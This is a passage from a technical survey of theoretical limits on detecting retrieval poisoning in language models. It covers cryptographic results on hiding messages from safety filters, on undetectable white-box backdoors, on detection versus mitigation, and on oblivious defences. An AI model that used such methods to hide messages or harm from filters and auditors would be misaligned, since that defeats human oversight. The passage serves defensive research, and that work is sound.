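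The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the filter is much faster than the model. The filter's designer can query the model during training, but the deployed filter doesn't have full access to the model's architecture and weights. The theorem shows only that some such models exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that theirs may be contrived. An ordinary language model doesn't decode secret messages from word choices and solve long puzzles to read them.

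The AV Filter in its usual form doesn't meet these conditions, because it runs the answering model and reads its attention. If the model solves the puzzle while answering, a defender who runs the model solves it too. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters that operate outside the model's internals, such as a perplexity filter or a small open model that screens text for a larger closed one.

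Ball and colleagues justify the speed limit by asking why anyone would use an untrusted model if the filter were just as capable. That makes sense when the model is the threat. In retrieval poisoning, the operator usually trusts the model but not the passages, so it is reasonable to run the model a second time as a check.

Two further theorems cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, even one slower than the model. In both, the model has a secret key for decoding the attacker's hidden message. One theorem assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and the other assumes secure public-key encryption. Neither applies if the defender can read the key from the model's weights. Both also require a model that is set up to help the attacker, which is not the case in retrieval poisoning.

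Ball and colleagues also show that a filter that rewords prompts fails if the hidden message survives the permitted edits. For filters that inspect outputs, they construct a model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can recognise the harmful answers, even one that runs longer than the model. But neither the filter nor the model can consult the measure of harm when it matters, and the model is built to hide the harm. A false answer from a poisoned passage can be hard to check simply because the defender may not know the truth.

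### The quality of an internal detector

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats access to internals as a way around such barriers. Once a defender can read a model's internal values, success depends on how accurate the probe is:

γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of bad cases that the probe detects, and specificity is the share of good cases that it does not flag. Guessing gives a γ of 0, and perfect detection gives 1. The AV Filter removed 86% of the poisoned passages that had worked and left 76% of clean sets unchanged, so its γ is about 0.62.

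The total variation distance between clean and poisoned sets is the highest γ that any detector can reach. But an attacker who optimises against the probe lowers its sensitivity, and the formula doesn't show how low that sensitivity can go.

### Detection and mitigation

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies a setting closer to that of a defender with full access. An honest trainer produces a model and sends it to an attacker, who replies with an input. A defence by detection must flag the input whenever the model would answer it wrongly. A defence by mitigation may instead produce its own correct answer. Both may flag ordinary inputs only rarely.

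For classification, where each input has one right label, a detector can provably be turned into a mitigation method, and vice versa. A detector built from a mitigation method compares the method's answer with the model's. If the method is reliable and the answers differ, the model must be wrong.

Factual question answering resembles classification, so the comparison could work there too. A system could answer once from all ten passages and once by keyword voting, then raise an alarm when the answers differ. But keyword voting isn't reliable enough. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests with search results, it lowered clean accuracy by about seven points, so the two methods must have disagreed on at least that share of clean questions on average, and each disagreement would be a false alarm.

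The comparison fails when a request has many good answers. Two good summaries of the same ten passages will differ, so a difference isn't evidence of an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection isn't. Inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to one input is itself a harder input. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it until one is too hard for the model. Encryption hides the difficulty of some inputs, so a detector can't tell that the model will fail. Mitigation is still possible because the defender can use fresh examples to handle harder inputs. If training took K examples, mitigation needs only about √K more, while detection fails even with many more than K.

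This theorem does apply to a detector that can run the model and read its internals, because the detector receives the model and any private information the trainer wants to pass on. But it requires advanced cryptographic tools: encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, and unforgeable signatures. The task is also artificial, and its attacker chooses the whole input, whereas an attacker in retrieval poisoning controls only a few passages. The constructed model fails because the input is too hard, rather than because it relied on a false source.

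Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learning task allows at least one of three things: a hidden watermark in the model, a defence against adversarial inputs, or an attack whose inputs look normal and fool all efficient defenders. They construct a task that allows such an attack, but show that defences exist for tasks of bounded VC dimension, a measure of how complex a set of classifiers is. They don't establish which of the three is possible for question answering from retrieved web pages.

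### Does seeing every weight settle it?

Research on backdoors shows that even full access to a model doesn't guarantee detection. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains two results that Goldwasser and other cryptographers proved earlier. A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any class of model from an auditor who can only query it. For one simple class, based on random Fourier features, the trainer can hide the backdoor even from an auditor who sees every weight and all the training data, if a certain mathematical problem is hard. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues place the ability to defend efficiently against backdoors between efficient learnability and obfuscation, which means scrambling a program so that reading its code doesn't help anyone understand it.

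These results concern a corrupted model. A poisoned passage leaves the weights unchanged, so the defender has an uncorrupted model and can repeat every computation that leads from the passage to the answer.

Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do this for some simple mathematical tasks. The idea is easiest to see when the true function f is linear and has no constant term, so that

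f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. If the attacker has corrupted the model's answer at x, the defender can pick r at random, query the model at x + r and at r, and subtract. Neither query is likely to hit a corrupted point, and the defender never learns whether x was one. Isolation defences for RAG likewise limit the damage from a poisoned passage without identifying it.

With an honest model, an attacker can't easily hide a false passage's influence behind a puzzle that only the model solves, because the defender can run the same model. The attacker would have to make that influence look like an honest passage's. Telling the two apart might then require hard computation, as in the cryptographic examples, or only a fact missing from the retrieved set, such as the year the bridge opened.
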